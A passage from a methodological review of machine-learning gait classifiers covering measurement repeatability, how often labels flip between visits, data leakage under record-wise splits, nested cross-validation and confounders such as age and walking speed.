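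Long-range correlation between strides is even harder to measure reliably. Piergiovanni and Terrier estimated its exponent from about 150 strides per walk and found an ICC of 0.23, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.54. Speed had an ICC of 0.99 in the same walks. Both figures are for the average of repeated walks, so a single walk would be less reliable. The exponent normally lies between 0.5 and 1, but its smallest detectable difference was 0.42. When the participants walked in time with a metronome, their average exponent fell from 0.74 to 0.39. This is a very clear effect for the group, but a fall of that size in one person would be within the error between repeat measurements. Piergiovanni and Terrier cite evidence that a good estimate needs more than 500 strides.

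Poor repeatability is a problem for classifiers that use stride-to-stride variability as a sign of disease. More than half of the features in Wang and colleagues' classifier measure this variability, and they were calculated from only about 213 strides per person. Some of these features may repeat well in patients. Healthy people all have fairly low variability, and the small differences between them are enough to lower the ICC. *Characterization of Walking in Mild Parkinson's Disease* reports more encouraging results in patients who did a six-minute walk at each of two sessions, with an ICC of at least 0.75 for 39 of 41 sensor features. Short recordings seem to be a large part of the problem.

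### How errors in the inputs reach the score

If the inputs of a linear classifier have weights $w_i$ and repeat errors $e_i$, the error in its score has variance

$$\sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j \,\text{Cov}(e_i, e_j)$$

The error in a classifier's score depends heavily on the covariances, which describe how far the errors in the inputs move together. For example, if a score is the plain average of 100 inputs, each with an error SD of 1, the score's error SD is 0.1 when the errors are independent and mostly cancel, but 1 when all the inputs share the same error. Gait curves are often closer to the second case, because walking a little faster changes most of the force curve at once. When the weights have mixed signs, some shared errors cancel and others add up.

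The repeatability of a classifier's inputs does not determine the repeatability of its score. *Development and Prospective Validation of Wearable Sensor-Based Gait Metric* reports excellent ICCs for gait features across two trials of a ten-metre walk by people with leg amputations, and presents this as support for using the features in a classifier. This is some support, but agreement between trials does not guarantee agreement between visits. Training offers little protection, because if each person contributes only one session, the learning algorithm cannot distinguish lasting features of someone's gait from those specific to that day, and it can give weight to both.

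### Two visits, two labels

The split into a session shift and stride-by-stride noise works for the score too. Let $\theta$ be a patient's true score, meaning the average over many sessions while the condition stays the same. The mean score over $n$ strides in session $s$ is

$$\bar{y}_s = \theta + d_s + \bar{e}_s$$

where $d_s$ is again the session shift and $\bar{e}_s$ is the average of the stride noise. If strides deviate independently, the variance of the session's mean score around $\theta$ is

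$$\sigma^2_{\text{session}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{stride}}}{n}$$

Suppose a classifier labels gait "impaired" when the score is above 0, and a patient's true score is 0.5. The session SD is 0.6 and the stride SD is 1.0. These numbers are invented, but the session shift is fairly modest, smaller than the noise in one stride.

With five strides per visit, the variance is $0.36 + 0.20 = 0.56$ and the SD is 0.75. A normally distributed score with a mean of 0.5 and that SD is above zero 74.8 percent of the time, so the classifier flags the patient on about three visits in four. Two visits give different labels when it flags the patient on the first and not on the second, or the other way round. The probability is

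$$2p(1-p) = 2 \times 0.748 \times 0.252 = 0.38$$

With 50 strides, the SD falls to 0.62 and the probability of different labels falls to 33 percent. With an unlimited number of strides, the probability would still be 32 percent. The formula divides the stride variance, but not the session variance, by $n$, so more strides only give a more precise estimate of how the patient was walking, or how the equipment was measuring, that day.

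Averaging over more visits makes the classifier's answer more repeatable. If each answer averages two visits with unlimited strides, the session SD falls from 0.6 to 0.42 and two such answers differ 21 percent of the time. With only five strides at each visit, they differ 29 percent of the time, which is still less often than answers based on any number of strides from a single visit. These figures assume that the session shifts are independent, but two visits on the same afternoon might share most of their shift.

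The chance that two answers differ depends heavily on how far the patient's true score is from the threshold. The table gives this chance for the same session and stride SDs as before.

| True score | One visit, 5 strides | One visit, 50 strides | One visit, unlimited strides | Average of two visits, unlimited strides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 47% | 45% | 45% | 40% |
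| 0.5 | 38% | 33% | 32% | 21% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 10% | 9% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |

A person exactly on the threshold is equally likely to get either label however much data the clinic collects, while five strides are enough to classify someone far from it. Extra visits make the most difference for people in between. A clinic can't distinguish these patients from the label alone, so there is good reason to report the score and its SEM too, and perhaps to refer uncertain cases to a clinician.

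We can also ask how many people in a whole group would get a different label at a second visit. If scores are normally distributed and the threshold is at the group's median, the share depends only on the ICC of the score:

$$\frac{\arccos(\text{ICC})}{\pi}$$

With an ICC of 0.5, a third of the group changes label when measured again. The share falls to 23 percent at 0.75 and 14 percent at 0.9, the level at which reliability is conventionally called "excellent". In real groups, fewer people may change label if most are either plainly healthy or plainly impaired, because few scores will then be near the threshold. Mild or early cases are more likely to be close to it, and clinicians might most want help with those.

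### How many strides are enough

In *How many strides are needed for reliable markerless gait analysis?*, Carvalho, Vanrenterghem and colleagues tested 29 healthy older adults in the laboratory twice, about nine days apart. They took 20 strides from each session, averaged random subsets of 2 to 19 strides, and used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to measure how well the two sessions agreed. When they averaged seven or more strides, the ICC of every joint angle and joint moment (the turning force at a joint) was within 10 percent of its highest value.

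They conclude that seven strides are generally enough. Further strides do bring little improvement, but the remaining error may not be small. For the forward and backward angle of the hip, the ICC was between 0.73 and 0.76 with seven strides or more. The variance formula predicts this flattening once the stride term is small compared with the session term. In the invented example above, the stride term is smaller than the session term at three strides, and at 28 it is a tenth as large.

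The team also found that using fewer strides in one session did less harm than using fewer in both, which is useful for patients who tire quickly. Seven strides are probably too few for many patients, because their strides vary more, and they are far too few for any measure of rhythm.

### What researchers have measured about the output

Khalil's team compared classifiers built on first and second attempts at the same task. The 262 participants with Parkinson's disease and 50 controls each wore one sensor on the lower back. They did the Timed Up and Go test twice, with less than a minute between attempts, and then twice more while counting backwards in threes. The team also split a longer walk into two halves and treated each half as a trial. For each trial, they trained random forests (collections of decision trees that vote on the label) to tell patients from controls.

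Accuracy averaged 1.8 percentage points lower with the second trial than with the first. The largest drops, 5 to 6 points, were in the counting task, and in one comparison accuracy was 3 points higher with the second trial. Accuracy for the group was therefore fairly stable, but this does not show that individual labels were stable. In separating mild Parkinson's disease from controls by the plain Timed Up and Go test, the classifiers correctly labeled 75.3 percent of people from the first trial and 73.6 percent from the second. These accuracies are compatible with fewer than 2 percent of people receiving different labels, if the classifiers made their mistakes on almost the same people, or with 51 percent, if they made them on entirely different people.

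The team trained a new model for each trial, so any difference between the results could come from the repeated walk, the retraining, or both. To measure repeat agreement, they would have had to run one fixed model on both trials from people outside its training data and count how many people received the same label twice.

Giving the models both trials raised average accuracy by only half a percentage point over the first trial alone, and Khalil and colleagues conclude that a single trial is enough for diagnosis. Based on the variance formula, one possible reason for the small gain is that a second trial within a minute shares the session's shift with the first. A second trial on another day could add more. The researchers call their design a best case because it leaves out day-to-day changes and sensor movement. Even so, the typical ICC of the selected sensor features was only 0.34 to 0.61,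 depending on the task and group, compared with 0.62 to 0.95 for total time. They report favouring features that varied between trials when selecting them for this analysis, so the full set may be more repeatable.

In *Exploring unsupervised feature extraction of IMU-based gait data in stroke rehabilitation*, Felius, Punt and colleagues (2024) studied features learned by a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress a recording into a few numbers and then rebuild the recording from them. Their network reduced about five seconds of data from a foot sensor to 12 numbers, which the team averaged over a two-minute walk. Stroke patients and healthy people repeated the walk the next day.

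The ICCs of the 12 learned features ranged from 0.37 to 0.90, and five were at least 0.75. These figures probably overstate the features' reliability, because the retest group combined slow-walking stroke patients with healthy adults, and wide differences between people raise the ICC. Some features may have been less reliable partly because participants had to turn round a cone every 14 metres, so those features could describe turning instead of a person's walking pattern. Walking speed had an ICC of 0.963, a figure the team took from an earlier study.

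Seven of the 12 features differed significantly between stroke patients and healthy people, but according to the reported ICCs, only three of those seven had good reliability (the paper's text says four). One of the others had an ICC of 0.45 even though it differed greatly between the groups. Such a feature could help a classifier tell the groups apart, but its value could change when the same patient is measured the next day.

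*Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Keystroke Biomarkers in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) is a good example, from outside gait research, of how to report repeatability. In the study, 31 people typed in two clinic sessions, weeks to months apart. The researchers fitted their model to each session separately and reported the ICC of its main output (0.903), the SEM (0.434) and the MDC (1.204). From these, a reader can see how far one person's result has to move before the change is likely to be more than measurement error. If the output were split at the median into a yes-or-no label, about 14 percent of people would get a different label at the second session, according to the formula above.

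None of these studies measures how often the same person gets the same label on two different days, and gait researchers appear to report that figure rarely. Many of the studies could not calculate it because they have only one visit from each person. This is true of the PhysioNet recordings of neurodegenerative disease and of *Confidence Filtering in Video-Based Gait Assessment* (2026), which predicts balance scores from 763 video clips of people with Parkinson's disease, all from single visits. In *Markerless Video-Based Gait Analysis for Motor Phenotyping in Individuals with Schizophrenia*, which classifies people with schizophrenia by their gait, the researchers say they still have to measure repeatability within and between sessions.

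Some existing data would allow a partial test. The Gutenberg database has repeated sessions from healthy volunteers, so anyone with a trained force-plate classifier could count how often a healthy person's label changes. GaitRec has repeated sessions from patients in rehabilitation, but many were recovering, so a change of label might be correct.

The percentage of matching labels can also overstate reliability because some labels match by chance. If a classifier randomly labels 90 percent of people "impaired" at each visit, the labels will still match for about 82 percent of people ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is about 0 for random labels and 1 for perfect agreement.

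### Comparing patients with their own baseline

Most of the variation in gait is between people. Subtracting a patient's earlier result from the current one removes everything that is constant about the person, such as height, build and lifelong habits. The difference can show that the patient's walking has changed, but not which disorder they have, and it cannot be calculated for a new patient, who has no earlier result.

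Subtraction doesn't remove session shifts. It brings in a second one. If the baseline is the average of $k$ earlier visits and the clinic compares it with one new visit, the smallest detectable change is

$$1.96 \times \text{SEM} \times \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{k}}$$

With the treadmill SEM of 0.078 metres per second, the minimal detectable change is 0.217 metres per second for one baseline visit, 0.19 for two and 0.17 for four. More baseline visits cannot bring it below 0.153, because the single follow-up visit has its own error. Averaging two visits before treatment and two after also gives 0.153, so a clinic gains more by repeating both assessments than by adding many baseline visits.

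These figures use one SEM for everybody, although Burdack and colleagues found that some people's gait shifts between sessions much more than others'. A clinic could estimate a separate SEM for each patient, but that takes many visits. With five visits, the 95 percent confidence interval for a person's true SD runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed value.

Researchers usually find the standard error of measurement (SEM) by measuring people twice while their condition stays the same, but patients in rehabilitation are supposed to improve. Caronni's team therefore used a statistical model with a separate starting speed and amount of change for each patient, and treated the remaining variation as measurement error. The SEM was 0.047 metres per second and the minimal detectable change (MDC) was 0.13 metres per second.

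That MDC is probably too small for comparing visits. The team had two measurements from each session, taken minutes apart. A model that lets every patient start at any level and change by any amount can match each patient's average in both sessions, so the effect of a good or bad day is included in the patient's estimated change. The remaining error is mostly the difference between measurements within a session. As a check, the team recalculated the MDC using only the patients whose results had stayed the same, and got 0.152. But this selection also leaves out anyone who had an unusually good or bad day.

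The same group has a simpler rule, which needs no SEM: a patient counts as improved if all five repetitions after treatment are better than the best of the five before it. If all ten repetitions were independent draws from the same distribution, this would happen by chance once in 252 cases. The real rate of false alarms is higher because a shift between sessions moves all five repetitions together. For walking speed, 53 of the 109 patients had improved by this rule and 57 by the MDC. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because both methods compare change with the spread within a session and so would tend to give the same wrong result when a patient has a good day.

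Improvement from practice can also be mistaken for recovery. In Caronni and colleagues' data, patients averaged 0.92 metres per second on the first of five walks in a session and 1.02 on the last two, a gain nearly as large as the MDC. The team treats the first walk as practice and excludes it when calculating the MDC. A clinic that used a patient's first walk as the baseline would measure an improvement before treatment began.

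Comparing patients with their own baselines produces more false alarms as more features are measured. Felius and colleagues compared 67 stroke patients at admission and discharge, using walking speed and the five learned features with good reliability. In 21 patients, at least one learned feature changed by more than its minimal detectable change (MDC). Some scores rose and others fell, and the team could not tell whether patients had recovered in different ways or the changes were measurement error. Chance could explain many of them. Each MDC has a 5 percent false alarm rate, so if the five features are independent, an unchanged patient has a 23 percent chance of exceeding at least one MDC, which would be about 15 of the 67 patients. Walking speed changed by more than its MDC in 20 patients, compared with about three expected by chance, and 19 of the 20 were walking faster.

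## Why test data must come from people the model has never seen

Most gait datasets contain many recordings of each person. These help researchers measure how much people's walking varies, but they can also make a classifier look far more accurate than it is. If some of a person's strides go into the training data and others into the test data, the model can easily recognise the person by their individual gait and repeat the diagnosis it learned for them. This doesn't help it diagnose a new patient, whose strides it has never seen.

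A record-wise split assigns individual recordings, strides or windows to the training and test sets regardless of who they came from. A subject-wise split keeps all of a person's data in one set. When people contribute more than one record, a record-wise split allows leakage, meaning that information about the test cases reaches the model during training.

### Four walkers

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain the problem with an invented example. One healthy person always walks at 1.0 metres per second and another at 0.4. One person with Parkinson's disease always walks at 0.6 metres per second and another at 0.2. Each person contributes ten records, and a program has to classify each record as healthy or Parkinson's from speed alone. Suppose the program uses a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each test record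 the label of the training record with the closest speed.

If we hold out one record at a time, the same walker's other nine records stay in the training data. They have exactly the same speed, so the program copies their label and gets all 40 records right. If we hold out all ten records of a walker, the program has to copy the label from somebody else:

| Walker held out | Closest remaining speed | Label given | Correct? |
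|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, 1.0 m/s | 0.6 (Parkinson's) | Parkinson's | No |
| Healthy, 0.4 m/s | 0.2 and 0.6 (both Parkinson's) | Parkinson's | No |
| Parkinson's, 0.6 m/s | 0.4 (healthy) | Healthy | No |
| Parkinson's, 0.2 m/s | 0.4 (healthy) | Healthy | No |

Saeb and colleagues also give 100 percent for the record-wise split, but "roughly 50%" for the subject-wise one, because they expect errors only for the slow healthy walker and the fast patient. A fixed cut-off at 0.5 metres per second would produce that result. The nearest-neighbour rule scores 0 percent because the two groups' speeds alternate, so everyone's nearest neighbour has the other diagnosis. Four people are too few for either 0 or 50 percent to be a good estimate of how well speed predicts Parkinson's disease. The 100 percent measures only how well speed identifies these four people, not how well it predicts the disease.

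### Checking whether a model recognises people

*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* reports a direct test of whether a model can appear to diagnose people by recognising them. The researchers used recordings of brain activity from people with and without major depression. They trained a model only to identify whose recording it was, then looked up the diagnosis of the person it named. This separated patients from controls perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. An ordinary diagnostic classifier also scored 1.000 with a record-wise split, but 0.959 with a subject-wise one. The subject-wise score shows that the recordings contained information about depression, but recognising people was enough to explain the perfect record-wise score.

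*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* describes another test, which reassigns the diagnoses at random among people but gives all of one person's records the same label. This breaks any link between the disease and the recordings, so a classifier tested on new people should do no better than chance. If it still beats chance with a record-wise split, it must be recognising individuals. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* reports this pattern for children's movements, and a classifier trained to identify the child made no errors.

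### How much the split changes the result

To find out what drives the inflation, Saeb and colleagues simulated patients and healthy people. Apart from a small term that everyone shares, they built each feature's value $x$ from three parts:

$$x = aD + bP + cR$$

Here $D$ is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, $P$ is a random value that stays the same in all of one person's records, and $R$ is a random value that changes from record to record. So $a$ sets the size of the disease effect, $b$ the between-person variability and $c$ the within-person variability. The team held $a$ at 0.5, varied $b$ and $c$ from 0 to 2, and trained random forests on 100 records per person.

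With only four people, raising $b$ alone hardly affected the record-wise error but greatly increased the subject-wise error. Larger differences between people make a new person harder to diagnose but a known person easier to recognise. The team then tested the trained models on ten newly simulated people to find the true error. The subject-wise estimate was close to this true error, while the record-wise estimate was far too low. The gap between the two estimates narrowed but did not disappear as the number of people rose to 32, because people in a larger group are harder to tell apart.

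The same team also used real smartphone recordings from 30 people sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and going up and down stairs. A random forest classified the activity from 2.56 seconds of data. With a record-wise split, its error was about 2 percent however many people the team included. With a subject-wise split, the error was 27 percent with data from only two people and fell to about 7 percent with all 30. Everyone performed all six activities, so identifying the person was not enough to identify the activity. But the model could learn how each participant sits or climbs stairs. A record-wise split can therefore inflate accuracy even when one person's records have different labels.

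Some kinds of model benefit from leakage much more than others. Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger (2026), in *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data*, compared ten classifiers on 623 sideways hops by 72 people who had had knee ligament surgery. The classifiers had to identify which people feared another injury, and half of them did. Extra trees, a close relative of the random forest, was 91 percent accurate with a record-wise split and 66 percent accurate on new people. Logistic regression, a linear method, fell only from 70 to 64 percent. It had one weight for each of ten features, which leaves little room to memorise 72 people, whereas a collection of trees can assign each person a small region of the data. A clinic relying on the record-wise results would have chosen extra trees for its 21-point advantage over logistic regression, but that advantage was only two points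 on new people.

Gait studies show similar drops in accuracy. *Region-Specific Information-Theoretic Feature Representation of Wearable Plantar Insole Signals* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.7 percent accuracy on PhysioNet's Parkinson's recordings when the data were split by stride, 93.4 percent when split by recording and 84.8 percent when split by person. The study used different features for strides and whole recordings, and the best classifier also varied, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

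Researchers still publish results from stride-level splits. In *MobileNetV2 for Multiclass Neurodegenerative Gait Analysis Using Bilateral Ground Reaction Force Images*, Krasteva, Stoyanov and Jekova (November 2026) reported 96.4 percent accuracy in identifying whether a person was healthy or had one of three diseases. They divided 15,056 gait cycles from 64 people at random, so the average person contributed about 165 cycles to the training data and 35 to the test data. They state that the result may not apply to new people.

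### One force estimator under both splits

Leakage also affects models that estimate a quantity rather than make a diagnosis. *Subject-Held-Out Evaluation of Deep Ground Reaction Force Estimators Across Two Laboratories* (Santos, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied neural networks that estimate the forces under the feet, and where they act, from the positions of markers on the body. Accurate estimates would let laboratories measure these forces without force plates. One dataset contained 279 trials of six people walking, running, jumping and making similar movements, and the other contained 434 trials of ten people lifting and moving patients.

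The team trained three networks under both splits, keeping each network's settings the same, and scored them by $R^2$, the share of variation in the measured values that the estimates explain. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always giving the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

| Dataset | Network | Split by trial | Split by person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and sport | Convolutional | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.040 |
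| Walking and sport | Convolutional-recurrent | 0.894 | 0.804 | 0.090 |
| Walking and sport | Convolutional-transformer | 0.791 | 0.727 | 0.064 |
| Patient handling | Convolutional | 0.777 | 0.583 | 0.194 |
| Patient handling | Convolutional-recurrent | 0.790 | 0.622 | 0.168 |
| Patient handling | Convolutional-transformer | 0.790 | 0.648 | 0.142 |

For patient handling, the train-test split affected scores more than the choice of network did. The best and worst networks differed by only 0.065 on new people, less than half the smallest inflation from testing on people already seen in training. Some of the gap between seen and new people may come from less varied training data, because a network tested on a new person has trained on at least one person fewer.

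An error in the coordinate frame had an even larger effect. The software rotated each recording, by about 138 degrees on average in the walking and sport data, so that the person always faced the same way. When it rotated the markers but not the measured forces, the network had to predict forces whose direction relative to the body changed from trial to trial. For the forward-backward force, the transformer network's $R^2$ was 0.108 with this mismatch and 0.675 without it. Because the mistake affects training and test data alike, a subject-wise split does not expose it, and a researcher might conclude that this force is hard to predict.

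Santos and colleagues propose a way to check, without a trained model, whether force and acceleration data are in the same coordinate frame. By Newton's second law, the total horizontal force should rise and fall with the body's horizontal acceleration. In the forward-backward direction, the correlation between the two was 0.29 when the frames matched and −0.11 when they did not. The force frame was stated for only eight of the 40 published force estimators that the team audited.

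All three networks worked reasonably well on new people from the same laboratory but failed on people from the other one, where their average $R^2$ was negative whichever laboratory supplied the training data. Predictions of vertical force were also poor, with a best score of 0.12. Turning a recording about the vertical axis does not change vertical force, so a mismatch in heading did not cause the failure. The laboratories had recorded different tasks with different equipment and marker placement, so these results cannot show how well a walking model would work in another gait clinic. Training on both datasets made almost no difference to the results for new people from either laboratory.

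### The case against subject-wise splitting

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents the views of two reviewers of Saeb et al's paper and a reply from Saeb's team. One reviewer, Max Little, argues that subject-wise splitting can itself mislead. Suppose each person's records cluster around that person's typical values but are otherwise independent. Shuffling all the records before splitting them gives the training and test data the same distribution, as the standard theory of cross-validation requires. Splitting by person breaks this requirement because the test person's cluster is missing from the training data. The model may then underfit, missing part of the pattern and looking worse than it should.

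Little's evidence for this is a real dataset in which one feature's distribution differed significantly between each held-out person and the rest. Successive records from the same person were almost uncorrelated, so he sees no evidence of the dependence between records that Saeb's team gives as the reason for splitting the data by person.

Little's argument is sound in theory, but a diagnostic clinic needs to know how accurate the model will be on new patients. Under his assumptions, a record-wise test estimates accuracy on more records from the same people. The next patient's records will form a new cluster, so the mismatch he objects to will also occur in clinical use. Saeb's team makes a similar point and adds that, with a record-wise test on a small dataset, a program would appear to diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of a person's nose.

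Underfitting is a more serious concern in small datasets. Researchers usually train the final model on everyone in the dataset, which is more people than they used to train the models they tested, so it may do somewhat better than the subject-wise estimate. In the smartphone experiment, the error fell from 27 to 7 percent as the number of people grew, which suggests how large this effect can be.

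Little also warns that a correct split can give false confidence. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model can learn to detect age, and testing it on new people from the same groups will not reveal this. Saeb's team agrees that subject-wise splitting is not strict enough, but still considers it much more meaningful than record-wise splitting. Little suggests running both splits and treating an unexpected gap between their results as a warning that the model may be recognising individuals.

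### When the model will know its user

The other reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, argues that the intended use should determine the split. If a clinic calibrates a tool to one patient, for example to follow symptoms over time, the tool will have that patient's earlier data when it is in use, so it is legitimate to train and test it on the same person. The test recordings should still come from sessions after those used for training, because a random split would train the model on recordings made after the ones it has to predict.

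*Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control* shows how much the choice of test data affects the measured accuracy of a program that controls a prosthetic arm from muscle signals. Accuracy was 98.5 percent when the researchers split short, overlapping windows of signal at random, and 90.8 percent when they kept each repetition of a movement together. It was 84.7 percent in a new session, after the user had taken the sensors off and put them back on, and 80.2 percent on new people. The 84.7 percent figure is the relevant one for someone who calibrates the arm once and puts it on again the next day. Gait also shifts between sessions, so a personal gait monitor needs to be tested on new sessions too.

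### Leaks that happen before the split

Putting different people in the training and test sets is not enough if an earlier step used everyone's data. Scaling is the mildest case. Many programs scale each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If researchers calculate these from the whole dataset, the test people slightly influence the training data. Li and colleagues avoided this by calculating both from the training set and applying them unchanged to the test set.

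Choosing features on the whole dataset is a more serious error because it uses the test people's diagnoses. Suppose a study has 600 features, none related to the disease. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about 30 will still appear to differ between patients and controls by chance. A classifier built on those 30 will seem to work on the test people because their data helped determine which features were selected. Researchers need to repeat the selection within each round of cross-validation, using only the people in the training set.

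Karbalaie and colleagues ranked 624 features once, on pooled data, before any cross-validation. They argue that this kept information from the test folds out of the comparison. But if the pool included the people they later tested, those people's labels influenced the choice of the top ten features, and even the 66 percent for extra trees may be too high. All the splits used the same ten features, so the feature selection would not explain the gap between their results.

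Oversampling makes extra examples of the smaller group, often by copying records or blending two similar ones. If researchers do this before splitting the data, a training example may be copied or blended from a test patient's walk. *Conditional Diffusion–Augmented Cascaded Multi-View Attention BiLSTM for Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Estimation*, a study from another field, correctly generates synthetic data only from the training participants in each round. Overlapping windows cause a similar problem because neighbouring windows are nearly identical, so *From Biosignals to Bedside*, a review of wearable monitoring, recommends splitting the data before cutting it into windows.

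Most models also have settings that must be chosen, or tuned, such as the number of trees or the size of a network. If researchers try many settings and report the best score on the test data, part of that score is luck. When Santos and colleagues tuned on a record-wise split in an earlier version of their study, the search selected networks several times larger, which could memorise more about each person, and the apparent inflation roughly doubled. Their final design still contains a small leak, because they tuned each network on one person per dataset who later also served as a test case. They note that these two people were among the harder ones to predict, but the settings may still have suited them.

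Nested cross-validation keeps tuning and testing apart by putting one cross-validation inside another. Karbalaie's team did it as follows:

1. Set aside one of the 72 people.
2. Divide the other 71 into three groups.
3. For each candidate setting, train on two groups and test on the third, until each group has been the test group once.
4. Retrain the model on all 71 people with the setting that did best on average.
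5. Test it once on the person set aside, then start again with the next person.

With 20 candidate settings, nested cross-validation would take $72 \times (20 \times 3 + 1) = 4{,}392$ rounds of training for each type of classifier. The nested results were within about two percentage points of those from leaving out one person at a time. The simpler test used default settings without tuning, so the small difference does not show that tuning leaks are harmless. Nested cross-validation seems to be uncommon. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a 2026 review of a neighbouring field, found it in only 7 percent of studies.

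### Why people count and strides do not

A large number of strides can also make a result look more certain than it is. If a classifier gets one of a person's strides wrong, it will probably get many of the others wrong too. Suppose a study tests $N$ people with $m$ strides each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes (right or wrong) of two strides by the same person. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent strides that would give the same certainty, is

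$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose a classifier is tested on 64 people with 235 strides each and labels 80 percent of the strides correctly. If all 15,040 strides were independent, the 95 percent margin of error would be 0.6 percentage points. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the effective sample size is 127 and the margin is 7 points. If the classifier gets either all or none of each person's strides right, $\rho$ is 1, the effective sample size is 64 and the margin is 10 points. Recording more strides per person helps very little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed $N/\rho$, which is 128 when $\rho$ is 0.5.

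In Karbalaie's data, the extra trees classifier averaged 67 percent accuracy across new people, with a standard deviation of 34 points between them. For 72 people, the margin of error is about 8 points, twice what we would get by treating the 623 hops as independent. The hops provided only as much information as about 140 independent ones. All ten classifiers scored between 63 and 69 percent, so the study provides little basis for choosing among them.

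These margins leave out the error that comes from the choice of training people, since a different group would have produced a different model. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) cites brain-imaging experiments in which cross-validation typically misjudged accuracy by about 10 percentage points in either direction, and argues that errors of this size are inherent to small samples.

Researchers can estimate the uncertainty properly by resampling people instead of strides. Krasteva and colleagues did this 10,000 times, drawing people at random with replacement and keeping all of their test cycles. Their 95 percent interval was still narrow, from 95.5 to 97.3 percent, probably because the network had trained on everyone and so did well on nearly everyone. The interval describes new strides by the same 64 people, so leakage can make a result look more certain, as well as more accurate, than it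 is.

*Subject-Level Classification of Osteonecrosis of the Femoral Head*, a study of patients whose hip bone tissue is dying, averages the classifier's probabilities over each person's strides to give one answer per person. The researchers also split, preprocessed and resampled the data by person.

### How far to trust published accuracies

Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes and found that 28 had split their data by record. Among the 47 studies that reported a usable figure, the median error was 5.6 percent with record-wise splits and 13.0 percent with subject-wise splits. The studies had different tasks, so leakage may not account for the whole difference. The two groups received similar numbers of citations, which suggests that readers paid little attention to the split.

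More recent surveys suggest that the problem remains. In the audit by Santos and colleagues, 21 of the 40 force-estimation papers clearly tested on new people, seven did not, and 12 did not report whether they had. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies published since 2020, chosen mainly because they were highly cited. The 40 that used gait or balance had a median accuracy of 96.1 percent, but only two of them tested the model on an independent dataset, and the reviewers rated all 40 at high risk of bias. One study reported 100 percent accuracy after testing on data that overlapped with its training data.

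The reviewers rated risk with an adapted version of PROBAST, a checklist for prediction models in which one bad answer is enough for a high-risk rating. One question was whether the researchers had tested the model on outside data, and 38 of the 40 gait studies would have failed on that point alone. Across all 264 studies, 98 percent were at high risk. Dropping that question lowers the figure to 81 percent, and also dropping the one about sample size lowers it to 45 percent. Most of the remaining studies are then rated unclear because they reported too little, and only one is at low risk. The high-risk rating makes the gait studies' median of 96.1 percent weak evidence of how well such classifiers diagnose new patients, but it does not show that all 40 studies had leaks.

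Reusing the same data across studies adds to the doubt. Of the 40 gait studies, 21 cited PhysioNet's gait database. Even if each team kept its test people separate, when many teams try methods on the same people and publish the ones that work best, some of those methods will work well on them by chance. Saeb's team raised the same problem for a single project, since developers who know the whole dataset can unintentionally adjust a model to it. They recommend isolating the test data from the beginning or running a pre-registered replication, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting new data.

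Pinto Neto and Pinho also found that larger studies tended to report lower accuracy. The correlation was weak overall (−0.22), stronger in studies that relied on cross-validation (−0.38) and absent in those with a single held-out test set (−0.01). Leakage could produce this pattern, because a model can recognise people more easily in a small group. Selective publication could also produce it, if small studies with lucky results are more likely to be published.

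## When the model reads age, speed or clinic instead of disease

A subject-wise split stops a classifier from scoring well by recognising patients it was trained on. Little warned that the classifier can still learn to detect age if the patients are older than the healthy volunteers. Age is then a confounder, a property that differs between the diagnostic groups and also affects gait. Confounders can lead to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that predicts the diagnosis in one dataset but is not the disease itself.

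### How a confounder produces accuracy

*Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem with a causal diagram in which Parkinson's disease and age both change gait, and age also raises the risk of Parkinson's disease. Recruitment can strengthen the link between age and diagnosis. In phone-based studies, younger people are more likely to enrol because they are more comfortable with the technology, while people with the disease have a stronger motive to take part. As a result, the healthy volunteers tend to be younger than the patients.

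In the simplest linear version, with every variable on a standard scale, the correlation between a gait feature and the diagnosis is

$$r = d + g \times a$$

where $d$ is the direct effect of the disease on the feature, $g$ is the effect of age on the feature, and $a$ is the correlation between age and diagnosis. If $d$ is 0.2, $g$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 0.6, the correlation is 0.5, and 0.3 of it comes from age. Training depends only on the total. In a clinic where patients and healthy people are equally old, $a$ is zero and the correlation falls to roughly 0.2.

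Differences in age, sex and body size can mislead a gait model because they affect walking, which makes $g$ nonzero. Gabet and colleagues showed that a model can estimate age and body mass from gait fairly well.

### Why speed is the hardest confounder

Unlike age, walking speed is affected by Parkinson's disease. *Gait parameters of Parkinson's disease compared with healthy controls*, a meta-analysis of speed in 69 studies with 2,932 participants, found that people with the disease walk about 0.17 metres per second more slowly than healthy people. It also found signs of publication bias, and correcting for this reduced the difference from 0.91 standard deviations to 0.62.

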